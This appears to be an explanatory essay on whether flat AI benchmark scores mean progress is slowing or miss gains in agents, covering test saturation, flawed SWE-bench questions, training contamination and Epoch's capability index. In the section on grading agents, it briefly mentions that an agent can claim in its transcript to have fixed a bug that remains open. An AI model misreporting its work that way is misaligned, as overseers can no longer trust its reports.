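# Do flat benchmark scores mean AI progress is slowing, or do they miss gains in agents?

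## What is the disagreement about?

Since late 2024, people who follow artificial intelligence have disagreed about how to interpret the test results of new language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models every few months and publish each model's scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On some familiar benchmarks, the newest models score only slightly higher than their predecessors, and some observers infer that progress must be limited.

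Scores on MMLU, a 2020 test of subjects from history to genetics and international law, illustrate the case for a slowdown. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Taken alone, these figures suggest that two years of work and a great deal of money produced a gain of less than four points. Sceptics need not think that progress has stopped. The sceptical essay *A Bear Case* predicts that models will keep improving, but expresses doubt that any known method of improving them will lead to artificial general intelligence, or systems that match people across almost all intellectual work.

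Critics of the inference from flat scores to slowing progress reply that it confuses three things: how a model scores on a test, how much training has improved it, and how useful it is on a long task. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. How serious this objection is depends on how tests, training and agents work, and a single software bug can serve as an example to explain all three.

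### One bug as an exam question

Suppose a company's website has a fault in its login code that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. An examiner can turn this into a test question by showing a model the twelve lines of the login function, saying that one line lets empty passwords through, and asking the model to pick that line from four options. The model answers once, and a program compares the answer with the key. A few hundred such questions make a benchmark, and the score is the percentage of right answers.

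*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls this format a single-turn evaluation, with one prompt, one response and some grading logic. It was the main way to test earlier language models. It is cheap and quick to run, and two people who run it will agree on the result. But the examiner has already done a good part of the job by noticing that something was wrong, finding the function responsible and cutting away the rest of the code.

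The question is also a verifiable task, meaning a computer can check its result quickly and automatically. Plenty of work on the same login page can't be checked this way. If a manager asks for code that colleagues will find easier to maintain, no program can judge the result in a few seconds, and two experienced engineers may well disagree. Lee observes that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, whereas tasks in a real workplace are often interconnected, and the goal may shift as people work.

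### What training does to the model

Developers train a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team including more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes the two that matter here. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model predicts what comes next in the data, and the training software adjusts the model's internal connections wherever the prediction is wrong. The data includes public code and public arguments about code, so a model that predicts them well has learned what a password check normally looks like, even though nobody taught it about login pages in particular.

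In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A model may take thousands of actions before it proposes a solution, and the solution's grade is then used as the training signal for every one of those actions. With the login bug, the model might try a hundred different repairs. If thirty of them make the site reject empty passwords, the software makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to those thirty.

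Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can grade the attempts, since no company can pay people to grade millions of them. Developers therefore use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Benchmark designers like verifiable tasks for the same reason, so training tasks resemble test tasks, and both may differ from the work employers want done. Much of the later argument depends on this overlap.

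### The same bug as an agent's job

Now suppose that nobody has found the faulty line. The company has only a codebase of several thousand files and a customer's complaint that a stranger got into her account. An engineer hands both to an agent, a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. The term is loosely defined. Older AI research used it for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper on how to evaluate agents, follows researchers who treat being "agentic" as a matter of degree.

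A language model alone only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, software that gives it tools and memory and calls it in a loop. The scaffold passes the complaint to the model, which outputs a request to search the files for the word "password". The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to open a file, and the scaffold opens it. After dozens of rounds, the model may have reproduced the fault, rewritten a line and run the site's tests. It may also have tried a different repair because the tests showed that the first one locked out customers who log in through another service. An error in round five can send the next thirty rounds in the wrong direction, which can't happen with the exam question because it has only one round.

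Agents are also harder to grade. In Anthropic's version of the login example, one test tries an empty password and another a missing one. Other programs scan the code for flaws and check that the security log records the blocked attempt, and a second language model judges the code's quality. The guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent can say in its transcript that it fixed the bug when the site still lets unauthorized users in.

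Automatic checks can also score a model too low. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task under the benchmark's scoring rule because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the designers had foreseen.

Some benchmarks test agents, so the contrast between "benchmarks" and "agents" in much of the public argument is a little misleading. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses real problem reports from popular open-source software projects and counts a fix as correct only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. It is clearer to distinguish short questions from long tasks, and long tasks that a program can grade from the work people want done.

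### How the three quantities come apart

Suppose an exam asks models to pick the faulty line of code, and last year's model already gets 95 out of 100 cases right. Developers put its successor through another round of reinforcement learning, and it learns to rerun the tests after each edit and undo any change that breaks something. The exam requires neither habit and leaves at most five points to gain, so the score hardly moves even though the model has improved a good deal.

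An agent can become more useful without further training of its model. If an engineer adds a tool for running tests to the scaffold, the agent improves while the model's exam score stays the same. Anthropic therefore treats an evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and scaffold together.

A benchmark score can also rise without any other useful improvement. For example, developers might train a model on a hundred thousand puzzles about finding the faulty line of code. The model's score would rise, but it would be no better at finding the right file among thousands.

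A real improvement in the agent may also be worth less than it looks. Suppose the agent now repairs 75% of bugs. If nothing shows which repairs failed, an engineer still has to check them all, and much of the saving disappears. The agent is even less useful when several attempts in a row must succeed, since the chance of three independent successes is 0.75³, or about 42%.

These cases show that benchmark scores and agent performance can diverge, but not that they usually do. The two are probably related, since a model that cannot find a fault in twelve lines of code is unlikely to find it in several thousand files. A flat score is therefore some evidence about agents, though how much depends on the test and the job.

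### Two gaps that people confuse

"Benchmarks are misleading" is a complaint that both camps make, and they often mean opposite things by it.

One complaint is that a benchmark score can stay flat while the agent becomes much better. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that tests made up of short tasks may create an illusion of slowing progress, because slight improvements at each step can greatly extend the length of task that a model completes.

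The other complaint is that scores rise without a matching rise in usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice, and often seem to overstate it. Sutskever told Patel that a user can ask a model to fix a bug and see it introduce a second one, then point out the second and see the model bring back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' results on difficult tests. One explanation he offered, as a conjecture, was that developers want good scores on release day and so take ideas for their training tasks from the tests. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but then has a less impressive career than a classmate who practised for 100. Ramez Naam argued in *The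 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in November 2026, that the best-known charts of AI progress come from benchmark tasks, and that agents inside AI companies manage far shorter tasks than those charts imply.

People underrate new models if they overlook a hidden gain and overrate them if they overlook the evaluation gap. Both can affect the same model, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tied on a widely read index once he set one of them below its maximum effort. In the same review, he judged that one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved extremely hard problems but had great trouble working out what its user wanted, neither of which was visible in the tied scores.

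The confusion is most harmful when someone answers a sceptic who cites exam scores by pointing to a steep rise on a benchmark for agents. If the measurement is sound, the sceptic has missed a gain. But agent benchmarks also usually test verifiable tasks, and they may have an evaluation gap too. For example, an agent that can fix isolated bugs in open-source projects may still be bad at working with a team.

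### The questions that decide the matter

The dispute comes down to five questions, and the answer to one does not settle the next.

1. Did scores stall? A single test can flatten because models have run out of capability, or because the test has reached saturation, the state in which, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define it in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, it no longer reliably separates the best models from one another. Composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, may tell a different story from any one exam. If scores did not stall in general, the sceptical inference loses its premise.

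2. Can small gains matter greatly to agents? This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a long job contains many steps at which something can go wrong, and partly a matter of whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes. A "yes" would break the link between a flat score and a stagnant agent. It would not show that any agent had improved.

3. Have agents improved? That takes measurements of long tasks, such as the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

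4. Does the improvement reach real work? Here the evaluation gap is the main worry, and the relevant evidence comes from workplaces, where people can compare what they get done with AI help and without it.

5. Will it last? A fast trend over the past year is a reason to expect more of the same next quarter, but only as long as whatever drove it (more computing power, say, or better training tasks) keeps coming. A sceptic who turns out to be wrong about the first three questions could still be right about this one.

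## Why did observers conclude that progress had stalled, and what was the reply?

According to the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication about AI, the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall" was coined in March 2022 by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI field. GPT-4's release a year later made the phrase look premature. But in November 2024, some of the people who had built the leading models began to describe a slowdown themselves.

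By the following spring, people who spoke of a plateau could mean that developers were getting less out of pretraining, that benchmark scores no longer tracked usefulness, or that language models lacked an ability that more training would never give them. Writers often shifted from one claim to another, but the claims rest on different evidence, and some have held up better than others.

### Smaller returns from pretraining

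Sutskever told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said, and now everyone was looking for the next thing. The remark mattered because he had been perhaps the most influential advocate of the view that more data, longer training and larger models would keep improving performance. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that his new company had far less money than its competitors, so he stood to benefit if ideas mattered more than spending.

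The Information, a technology news outlet, had just reported on Orion, a model OpenAI was developing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who used or tested the finished model said it improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better with language but perhaps no better at coding, and it looked more expensive to run. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of good data. Companies were running out of high-quality text, and the machine-generated text they added made the new model resemble the old ones.

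These accounts were anonymous, but outsiders could soon check them. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it only slightly better than GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed people in April. The machine-learning author Andriy Burkov wrote of the two releases that, unless developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to reason, "increasing its size no longer provides benefits" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

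The claim that extra pretraining brought no benefits at all goes further than the evidence. Defenders of GPT-4.5 replied that it had scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a coding test built from real problem reports. GPT-4 had started from a very low score, and two years of other changes separated the models, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with the claim. Sceptics answered that researchers had to devise new tests when GPT-4 appeared, but not when GPT-4.5 did.

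Part of the disagreement was about what it means for scaling to work. "Scaling laws" describe how a model's errors in predicting the next word shrink as its training grows. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis accepted these laws but denied that they measure intelligence or usefulness. For example, if developers have already trained a model on most published books and then add ten billion product reviews, its average error will keep falling because it gets better at predicting reviews, but nobody will find it much better at repairing a login page.

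The Obsolete Newsletter concluded from the November reports only that returns to pretraining seemed to be levelling off, not that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall. Its main reason was o1, which OpenAI had released in preview that September and had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On a technical benchmark, o1 did better the longer it worked on each answer. But each equal gain in performance required multiplying the computing power, and OpenAI left the amounts off its chart. The preview version also cost developers six times as much as GPT-4o. The newsletter added that whether longer thinking would help on long tasks would depend heavily on how often the model made errors and whether it corrected them.

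Early 2025 was a poor time to judge the whole field, because companies had spent years enlarging pretraining runs but only months enlarging reinforcement learning, mostly in mathematics, logic and code. Burkov noted that they had only recently extended reinforcement learning to factual questions that require a model to run several searches, an early case of training a model to use tools. The pretraining claim was probably right in its modest form, but it gave little indication of what reinforcement learning would do.

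### High scores and disappointing work

A different complaint came from a startup founder whose product relied on the models. He posted *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* in March 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI researchers read, and it also appeared as ZeroPath's *On Recent AI Model Progress*. He and three friends had founded ZeroPath the previous June to build software that scans large codebases for security holes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team swapped it in for GPT-4o, and scores on their internal benchmark soon began to approach the maximum. The next two versions of Sonnet brought a minor improvement and then an even smaller one. No other new model made a significant difference, although public benchmark scores kept rising. The scanner improved a lot after August 2024, but the gains came from ordinary engineering. Founders in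 other industries told him that they too saw impressive benchmark scores but mediocre results in their products.

He wondered whether AI companies were cheating by training on the test questions, and guessed that this was partly true. Others in the discussion gave reasons to doubt that it explained much. The search company Kagi kept most of its test questions private and still ranked the models in a similar order. A Google DeepMind employee described several layers of checks against leaked questions, but conceded that the company does tune its models towards notable benchmarks.

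The founder's better explanation was that the tests left out the hard part of the work. In public security tests, the model answers questions about isolated blocks of code or gets a small web application with an explicit challenge. A professional has to navigate a codebase too large to read at once and work out what the application is supposed to protect. He also suspected that developers had trained the models to sound clever in conversation. When he told them to report only flaws that affected a live service, they kept listing theoretical ones.

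One weakness in his evidence is that it depends on the scaffold, the software built around a model. A team that builds a scaffold for one model and then plugs in another may see much less than the new model could do. OpenAI's early reasoning models were poor agents without a specially built scaffold, and another developer of security tools admitted that his team hadn't yet tuned its prompts for them. An OpenAI employee who ran evaluations conceded a good deal of the founder's case but thought "narrow" was a fairer word than "bullshit", because the gains in mathematics and tightly specified coding were overwhelming, while the public evidence for broader gains was weaker.

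The founder also bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of extremely difficult expert questions, would still be unemployable as a software engineer. People who score high on an intelligence test tend to do better at many other things, a correlation that can hold because people don't train for the test. Developers do train models for tests, or for similar tasks, so we can't safely infer a model's other abilities from its score. A programmer in 2025 might lose any coding contest to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still find that it couldn't do his job for an hour without constant supervision, although many people with the same contest scores could have taken over the job.

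Benchmark scores can misrepresent how much models have improved. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4 did barely better than guessing, and about eighteen months later the best models outscored human experts. But the models' usefulness as research assistants improved less than those scores suggest, because GPT-4 already knew much of the science and its successors still had trouble deciding which part of a messy problem mattered.

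This argument shows that passing an exam doesn't prove a model can do a job, but not that the abilities exams miss had stopped improving. If nobody can measure those abilities, nobody can measure how fast they improve, and personal impressions are a poor substitute. A model could go from hopeless to nearly adequate over two years while a user who needs it to be adequate reports no progress.

Revenue offers a rough check on whether benchmark scores are rising faster than AI's usefulness. In December 2024 the blogger behind Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for the end of 2025 that proved somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI revenue. If scores were outpacing usefulness, one would expect the opposite. But revenue is only weak evidence of work done, because customers can pay for a product in the hope that it will become useful.

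The founder's own field offers better evidence. In 2024 Google's security team, Project Zero, found that models could identify real flaws on small benchmark problems if people gave them a good deal of structure and help. According to *A flood of useful security reports* (Alden, 2026), Anthropic was reporting by February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found real vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other critical software with far less scaffolding. A reader later asked under the LessWrong post whether Opus 4.5 had changed the picture, and someone, apparently the founder, replied "Completely different". He may well have been right that little changed for his product between August 2024 and March 2025, but he had wondered whether this revealed something lasting about the gap between benchmark scores and real work, and it was a pause of months.

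### An ability that training does not supply

*A Bear Case*, which Ruthenis published on LessWrong on 5 March 2025, offers a theory of why models can score impressively yet work poorly. In his view, a model is good at problems whose solutions appear in its training data, and at problems very close to those, but not at a whole field, as a person is. A model might therefore solve one problem and fail a similar one that anyone who could solve the first would find just as easy. Users overlook this, he argued, because they don't know what is in the training data and because they do some of the thinking themselves, for instance when they pick the one good idea out of a list and credit the model with it.

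He thought models lacked agency, by which he meant the ability to stay on course once a task becomes too complex for the patterns they have memorised. He saw no improvement in this since GPT-3.5. Agents broke down in complex codebases and got stuck in loops when they played games. He took the industry's elaborate scaffolds as an admission that the models lacked agency. If they had even a little autonomy, he reasoned, AutoGPT, a crude scaffold from early 2023, would already have brought it out.

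*My AI Predictions for 2027* similarly argues that models lack "deep thinking". It acknowledges that this theory is a guess based on experience with real coding problems, where models looked brilliant one minute and like "a shrimp that knows Python" the next.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2025, based its sceptical argument on the near-zero scores of leading models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be manageable for people and hard for AI. It described progress since GPT-3.5 as slow and incremental. One critic replied that the step from infant to toddler may be more profound than the step from undergraduate to doctorate, but the later step is the one that makes new research possible. The critic also thought that, for coding, people would credit recent models with the most practical value. The ARC-AGI-2 scores were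 evidence that models lacked a skill in early 2025, but not that they would continue to lack it, and scores on the test later rose far above zero.

Several of Ruthenis's readers gave his rough picture a probability of 60% to 80%. In the comments under *A Bear Case*, one critic said that anyone who thinks models lack some ability should design a test that they can't pass without it, since people kept trying and models kept passing. Another reader replied that test designers choose tasks that are easy to grade, which are exactly the tasks that training can master. He proposed letting models look for paid work on freelance platforms instead. A researcher at METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, agreed that relying on easily graded tasks was a big limitation of a paper then in progress.

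The critics also doubted that abilities that models lacked would require a breakthrough. They pointed to a public contest in which programmers had cut the time to train a small language model by a factor of 15 through 21 separate improvements. Ruthenis replied that nobody got the car by improving the horse. The contest shows that small advances can add up, but its entrants were making a known process faster, which is easier than producing an ability no model has.

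The most direct reply was that autonomy was already improving quickly. Its supporters cited METR's tests, on which the best public models of early 2025 roughly matched professional programmers on tasks of about an hour and did worse on longer ones. Such a model would do badly on a three-hour job, as the sceptics had seen. They would have seen this whether agents had stalled or were improving quickly but were not yet good enough.

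### Did the sceptics confuse training gains with useful agents?

The paper on diminishing returns by Sinha and colleagues makes the clearest statement that flat benchmark scores missed gains in agents. In *AI Hedonic Treadmill*, the blogger kmad singles out its key claim that if a model's economic value depends on how long a task it can finish, more computing power may be worth paying for even while scores on short tasks barely rise.

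This argument is valid but limited. It shows that nearly flat scores on short questions don't imply that models are no more useful than before. Someone who knew only the MMLU scores, or only that GPT-4.5 felt like a slightly better GPT-4, could conclude little about agents. But the sentence is conditional, and the work of checking can leave a longer task worth little more than a short one.

The reply also doesn't answer the two most serious sceptics. The ZeroPath founder judged usefulness by running models in a scaffold on large codebases, not by exam scores, and found that usefulness stayed flat while scores rose. Ruthenis already agreed that long tasks were what mattered, but complained that models weren't getting better at them. The claim that benchmarks miss the gains in agents assumes those gains exist, which both men disputed, so answering them required evidence of better agents.

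Many programmers thought they saw gains in agents at the end of 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 for use in Claude Code, its scaffold for programming. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) quotes Willison, who described models that get "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" and can suddenly handle much harder coding problems. In February, Willison (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

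This is what we would expect if the reply were right, but an invisible line is a risky explanation because anyone can use it to explain away a flat score. It predicts nothing unless somebody says beforehand where the line is. These witnesses were also reporting impressions, and they were describing programming, where AI developers had concentrated much of their training.

Other programmers disagreed with them. In the discussion of the weekly newsletter *AI #149*, around New Year 2026, one wrote that he could detect "basically no change since August". He had tried giving Opus 4.5 a detailed specification, then a minimal one, and neither worked. Another, who worked on a million-line codebase, called the same model a vast improvement. It had converted about 2,000 lines of tests to a new framework with few corrections, and he now found it worthwhile to use agents for 80% to 90% of his code changes.

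The tasks they gave the model explain much of the difference. The disappointed programmer wanted it to build a note-taking application from scratch, using a description in English. The satisfied one was mostly reworking existing code, so the old version already showed what the new one had to do. Even he considered the model a powerful tool and nothing like an employee.

### How the predictions in *A Bear Case* have fared

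Ruthenis deserves credit for writing down many claims that others could check, though he declined to say whether or when investment in AI would collapse.

| Prediction of March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will continue the pattern | Failed for GPT-6 on measured ability; untested for size alone |
| FrontierMath will probably fall by the end of 2025 | Too early for its hardest tier, which fell in September 2026 |
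| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond easily verified work | Disputed |
| Models will raise productivity mostly as tools for skilled people | Held at the start of 2026; disputed since |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Failed as a general rule, though some cases fit |
| Companies that replace staff with AI on a large scale will lose to those that don't | Untested |
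| Competing views will have lost their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Failed |
| In the 2030s language models will be useful tools, and AGI will need a different approach | Untested |

The GPT-5 prediction is hard to score because it concerned models made far larger by pretraining alone, and Ruthenis expected OpenAI to give the name to something else. He had also dismissed future jumps on benchmarks as meaningless in advance, so benchmark results can't count against his theory, which makes it harder to test.

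FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when Epoch added that tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. The sceptic had expected this kind of benchmark to be beaten sooner and to matter less.

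The claim about reinforcement learning depends on what counts as easily verified. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reported in March that scores on tests of operating a computer had roughly doubled in six months, and that agents could now answer emails and post on social media, though so slowly that he would have preferred to do the tasks himself. It is unclear whether this is a gain outside easily verified work, because a program can check that an agent sent an email, but checking that it was the right email to send is harder. Developers may also keep finding ways to automatically grade more kinds of work, as they did with web research. The prediction could then remain technically true but apply to less and less work.

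His argument about scaffolds has held up less well. If needing so much help was strong evidence that models had no autonomy, a falling need for help should count as evidence that they have some. The security researchers saw that need fall.

On innovation, *AI #149* and its comments give each side an example, both from the list of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The makers of an AI agent announced that it had solved problem 897 entirely on its own, but readers then found an essentially identical solution in the literature, much as Ruthenis would have predicted. Soon afterwards, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved problem 728 more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. As far as he knew, nobody had published that result before, although similar results by similar methods existed. One such case is enough to disprove a general claim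 that AI cannot innovate, though it is some way from creating a new field of science.

Ruthenis made one exception. He wrote that if AI "solved" mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. A near-perfect score on a few dozen problems does not meet that condition, and he had expected AI to beat FrontierMath without solving mathematics as a whole.

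## What does a flat benchmark score show?

A flat score can mean that newer models are no better at what the test measures, but it has three other common causes, and all four look much the same on a chart. The test may be nearly solved, which leaves few points to gain. Some of its questions may be faulty, so that right answers are marked wrong. The gap between two models may also be smaller than the chance variation that comes from which questions are on the test.

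### A gain of three points

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 5 of them. For simplicity, assume that no model gets a mark on those 5, so the highest possible score is 95. An older model scores 90 and a newer one scores 93.

The older model then missed 5 of the 95 valid questions (5.3%), and the newer one missed 2 (2.1%). The three-point gain means errors fell by more than half. Someone relying on the answers would get a wrong one about once in 48 questions instead of once in 19.

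That conclusion needs checking because the 100 questions are only a sample of the possible questions, and another 100 would have given somewhat different scores. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. The standard error is 3.0 points for the older model and 2.6 for the newer one. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 3.9 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

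Usually both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison fairer. In the best case for the newer model, it got every question right that the older one did, plus three more. But if two equally good models disagreed on three questions, all three would favour the newer one an eighth of the time. The scores are therefore consistent with either a halving of errors or no improvement. If the models answered different questions, each would need about 660 of them before a three-point gap exceeded the usual 95% margin.

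Each cause of a flat score can be checked separately. Experts can read the questions that the best models still miss, and if most of those are faulty, the test can no longer measure improvement, whatever the score. Adding questions reduces the sampling error. If the test has become too easy to show gains, a better model should score higher than earlier ones on a harder test of the same skill. A real halt in progress is the best explanation only when scores are well below the ceiling on many sound questions and harder tests of the same skill are flat too.

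The case for a slowdown began with MMLU. This exam has thousands of questions, so its sampling error is well under one percentage point. The rise from 86.4% to 90.2% meant 28% fewer errors. If 5% of the questions were faulty, as in the example, it meant 44% fewer avoidable errors. That is a respectable gain for two years, and the test had little room to show a larger one.

### What auditors found in the questions

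The share can be higher than the 5% in the example. Developers long led their announcements of coding models with the score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test built from real problem reports. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

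*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* mentions that some of these tests are too narrow and others too wide. In the login example, a narrow test would reject a sound repair because the engineer named a new function differently than the original fix did. A wide test would also check something that wasn't in the customer's complaint, such as the wording of an error message.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, therefore had tests that could reject a correct solution. A model that fixed every bug but never guessed the tests' unstated requirements might stall at around 84%, and its successors' scores would look flat. The auditors checked only part of the set, so the true number of flawed problems could be higher. But the 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to the rest, because the auditors chose problems that models had failed.

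The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This raises scores, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass even an unreasonable test. Near the top of the scale, scores could therefore stay flat while models get better at engineering, or rise because models recall more of the fixes. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI competes on the benchmark, so it was not a neutral judge, but Epoch also rated it "Flawed" in September.

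Epoch also had to correct its own work. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces the institute's announcement. After the corrections, all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly similar, as one would expect if the errors had lowered every score in roughly the same way. Faulty questions can seriously weaken the claim that models solve a particular share of a subject without much weakening the claim that one model is better than another.

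### How many benchmarks have stopped working

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* tries to measure how common the problem is. It covers 60 text-only benchmarks with usable public results, drawn from 61 reports in which developers described their models and from widely cited academic tests.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone can expect on that test. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to that level, they call it stagnation. The distinction matters for the argument about a slowdown because stagnation can end. The team's conference slides give the example of ARC-AGI-1, the first of a series of visual puzzle tests, where scores clustered far below the ceiling until a new kind of model arrived. By July 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified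 a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

The team measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the score gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The team counts 0.7 or more as high saturation and found 29 of the 60 benchmarks at that level, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

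These counts depend heavily on the team's decision to treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions when calculating the standard error. The team does this because large tests have tiny standard errors. A test with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If the best and fifth-best models scored 93 and 90 on a test with 100 actual questions, the method would treat it as having 10 and give an index of 0.94, or very high saturation. Using all 100 questions would give an index of 0.56, which the paper classes as moderate.

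The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, was almost the same in both versions. Only 18% of them stayed in the same category, though most of the rest moved just one category up or down. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure, and the ranking is more reliable.

The index also has no separate measure of the ceiling. It uses the best score so far instead, so five models bunched at 20% would look as saturated as five bunched at 95%. The paper acknowledges this limitation, which means that some of the 29 may be tests on which scores have stalled but models still have plenty of room to improve.

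What, then, keeps a benchmark useful? The team tested several common beliefs, and most of them failed.

- Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference. The sample held only 4 private benchmarks against 56 public ones, however, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.
- Tests that ask for a written answer saturated about as often as tests with fixed options.
- Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.
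- Tests that experts had written held up better than others of similar age.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the team considered all the properties together. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. Considered on its own, the age trend is too weak to rule out chance. The 43% may be more striking, because it means many of the newer tests had already stopped separating the best models. Larger tests were less saturated, but that result is partly built in, because the index is calculated partly from the number of questions. Writing more questions is still sound advice, for the reason shown in the three-point example.

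None of this is evidence that a plateau on an old, popular test means a plateau in ability. The study also can't show that ability is still improving, because it compares models at a single moment, and the top five models' scores would be just as close together if progress had stopped.

### Why a percentage point is not a unit of progress

Even on a sound test with thousands of questions, a percentage point does not represent a fixed amount of progress, because its value depends on which questions the designers chose. If they wrote sixty problems that all depend on one technique, a model's score will jump when it learns that technique. If they wrote none at the level where models are now improving, the score will stay flat.

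For the same reason, a score of 50% on a mathematics test does not mean that a model is halfway to mastering mathematics, and a gain of ten points this year is not necessarily smaller progress than a gain of twenty last year. Scores are usually good enough for ranking models, but they are much worse for measuring how fast models improve, which is the central question in the debate about a slowdown.

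The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid this problem. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and its slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models get better. It infers difficulty from the results of models that have taken several of the same tests, rather than setting it by hand.

The standard formula for a scale of this kind is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Take two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.2. The old one has a difficulty of 120 and the new one 140. Three models, each 20 points better than the last, would do as follows.

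| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 50% | 2% |
| Second | 140 | 98% | 50% |
| Third | 160 | 99.97% | 98% |

The third model improves on the second by exactly as much as the second did on the first, but scores on the old test rise by 48 points at the first step and only 2 at the next. Anyone who kept using the old test would report that progress had slowed sharply. The new test would have been no use at the start, because strong and weak models would both have scored close to zero. The second model took both tests, so its results can be used to put all three models on one scale.

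Epoch AI set the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. These anchors are arbitrary, and Epoch AI compares the index to Elo ratings in chess, which have no maximum. Different anchors would change every yearly gain by the same proportion, so they would not affect whether the rate of improvement had doubled.

Three other assumptions matter more. The first is the shape of the curve. A different formula could stretch or squeeze the top of the scale, making a steady rise look like a surge or a slowdown. The second is that a single number can represent a model's ability. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. The third is that the benchmarks in the index are representative. People tend to build tests that are easy to grade and that separate current models,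 so dozens of tests may miss the same abilities. The ECI would keep rising even if models had stopped improving at work that no benchmark tests.

The estimates also shift as Epoch adds results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one edition of Epoch's table and 153.1 in a later one. Globaia notes that Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, whose values shouldn't be mixed with Epoch's.

### Have scores stalled?

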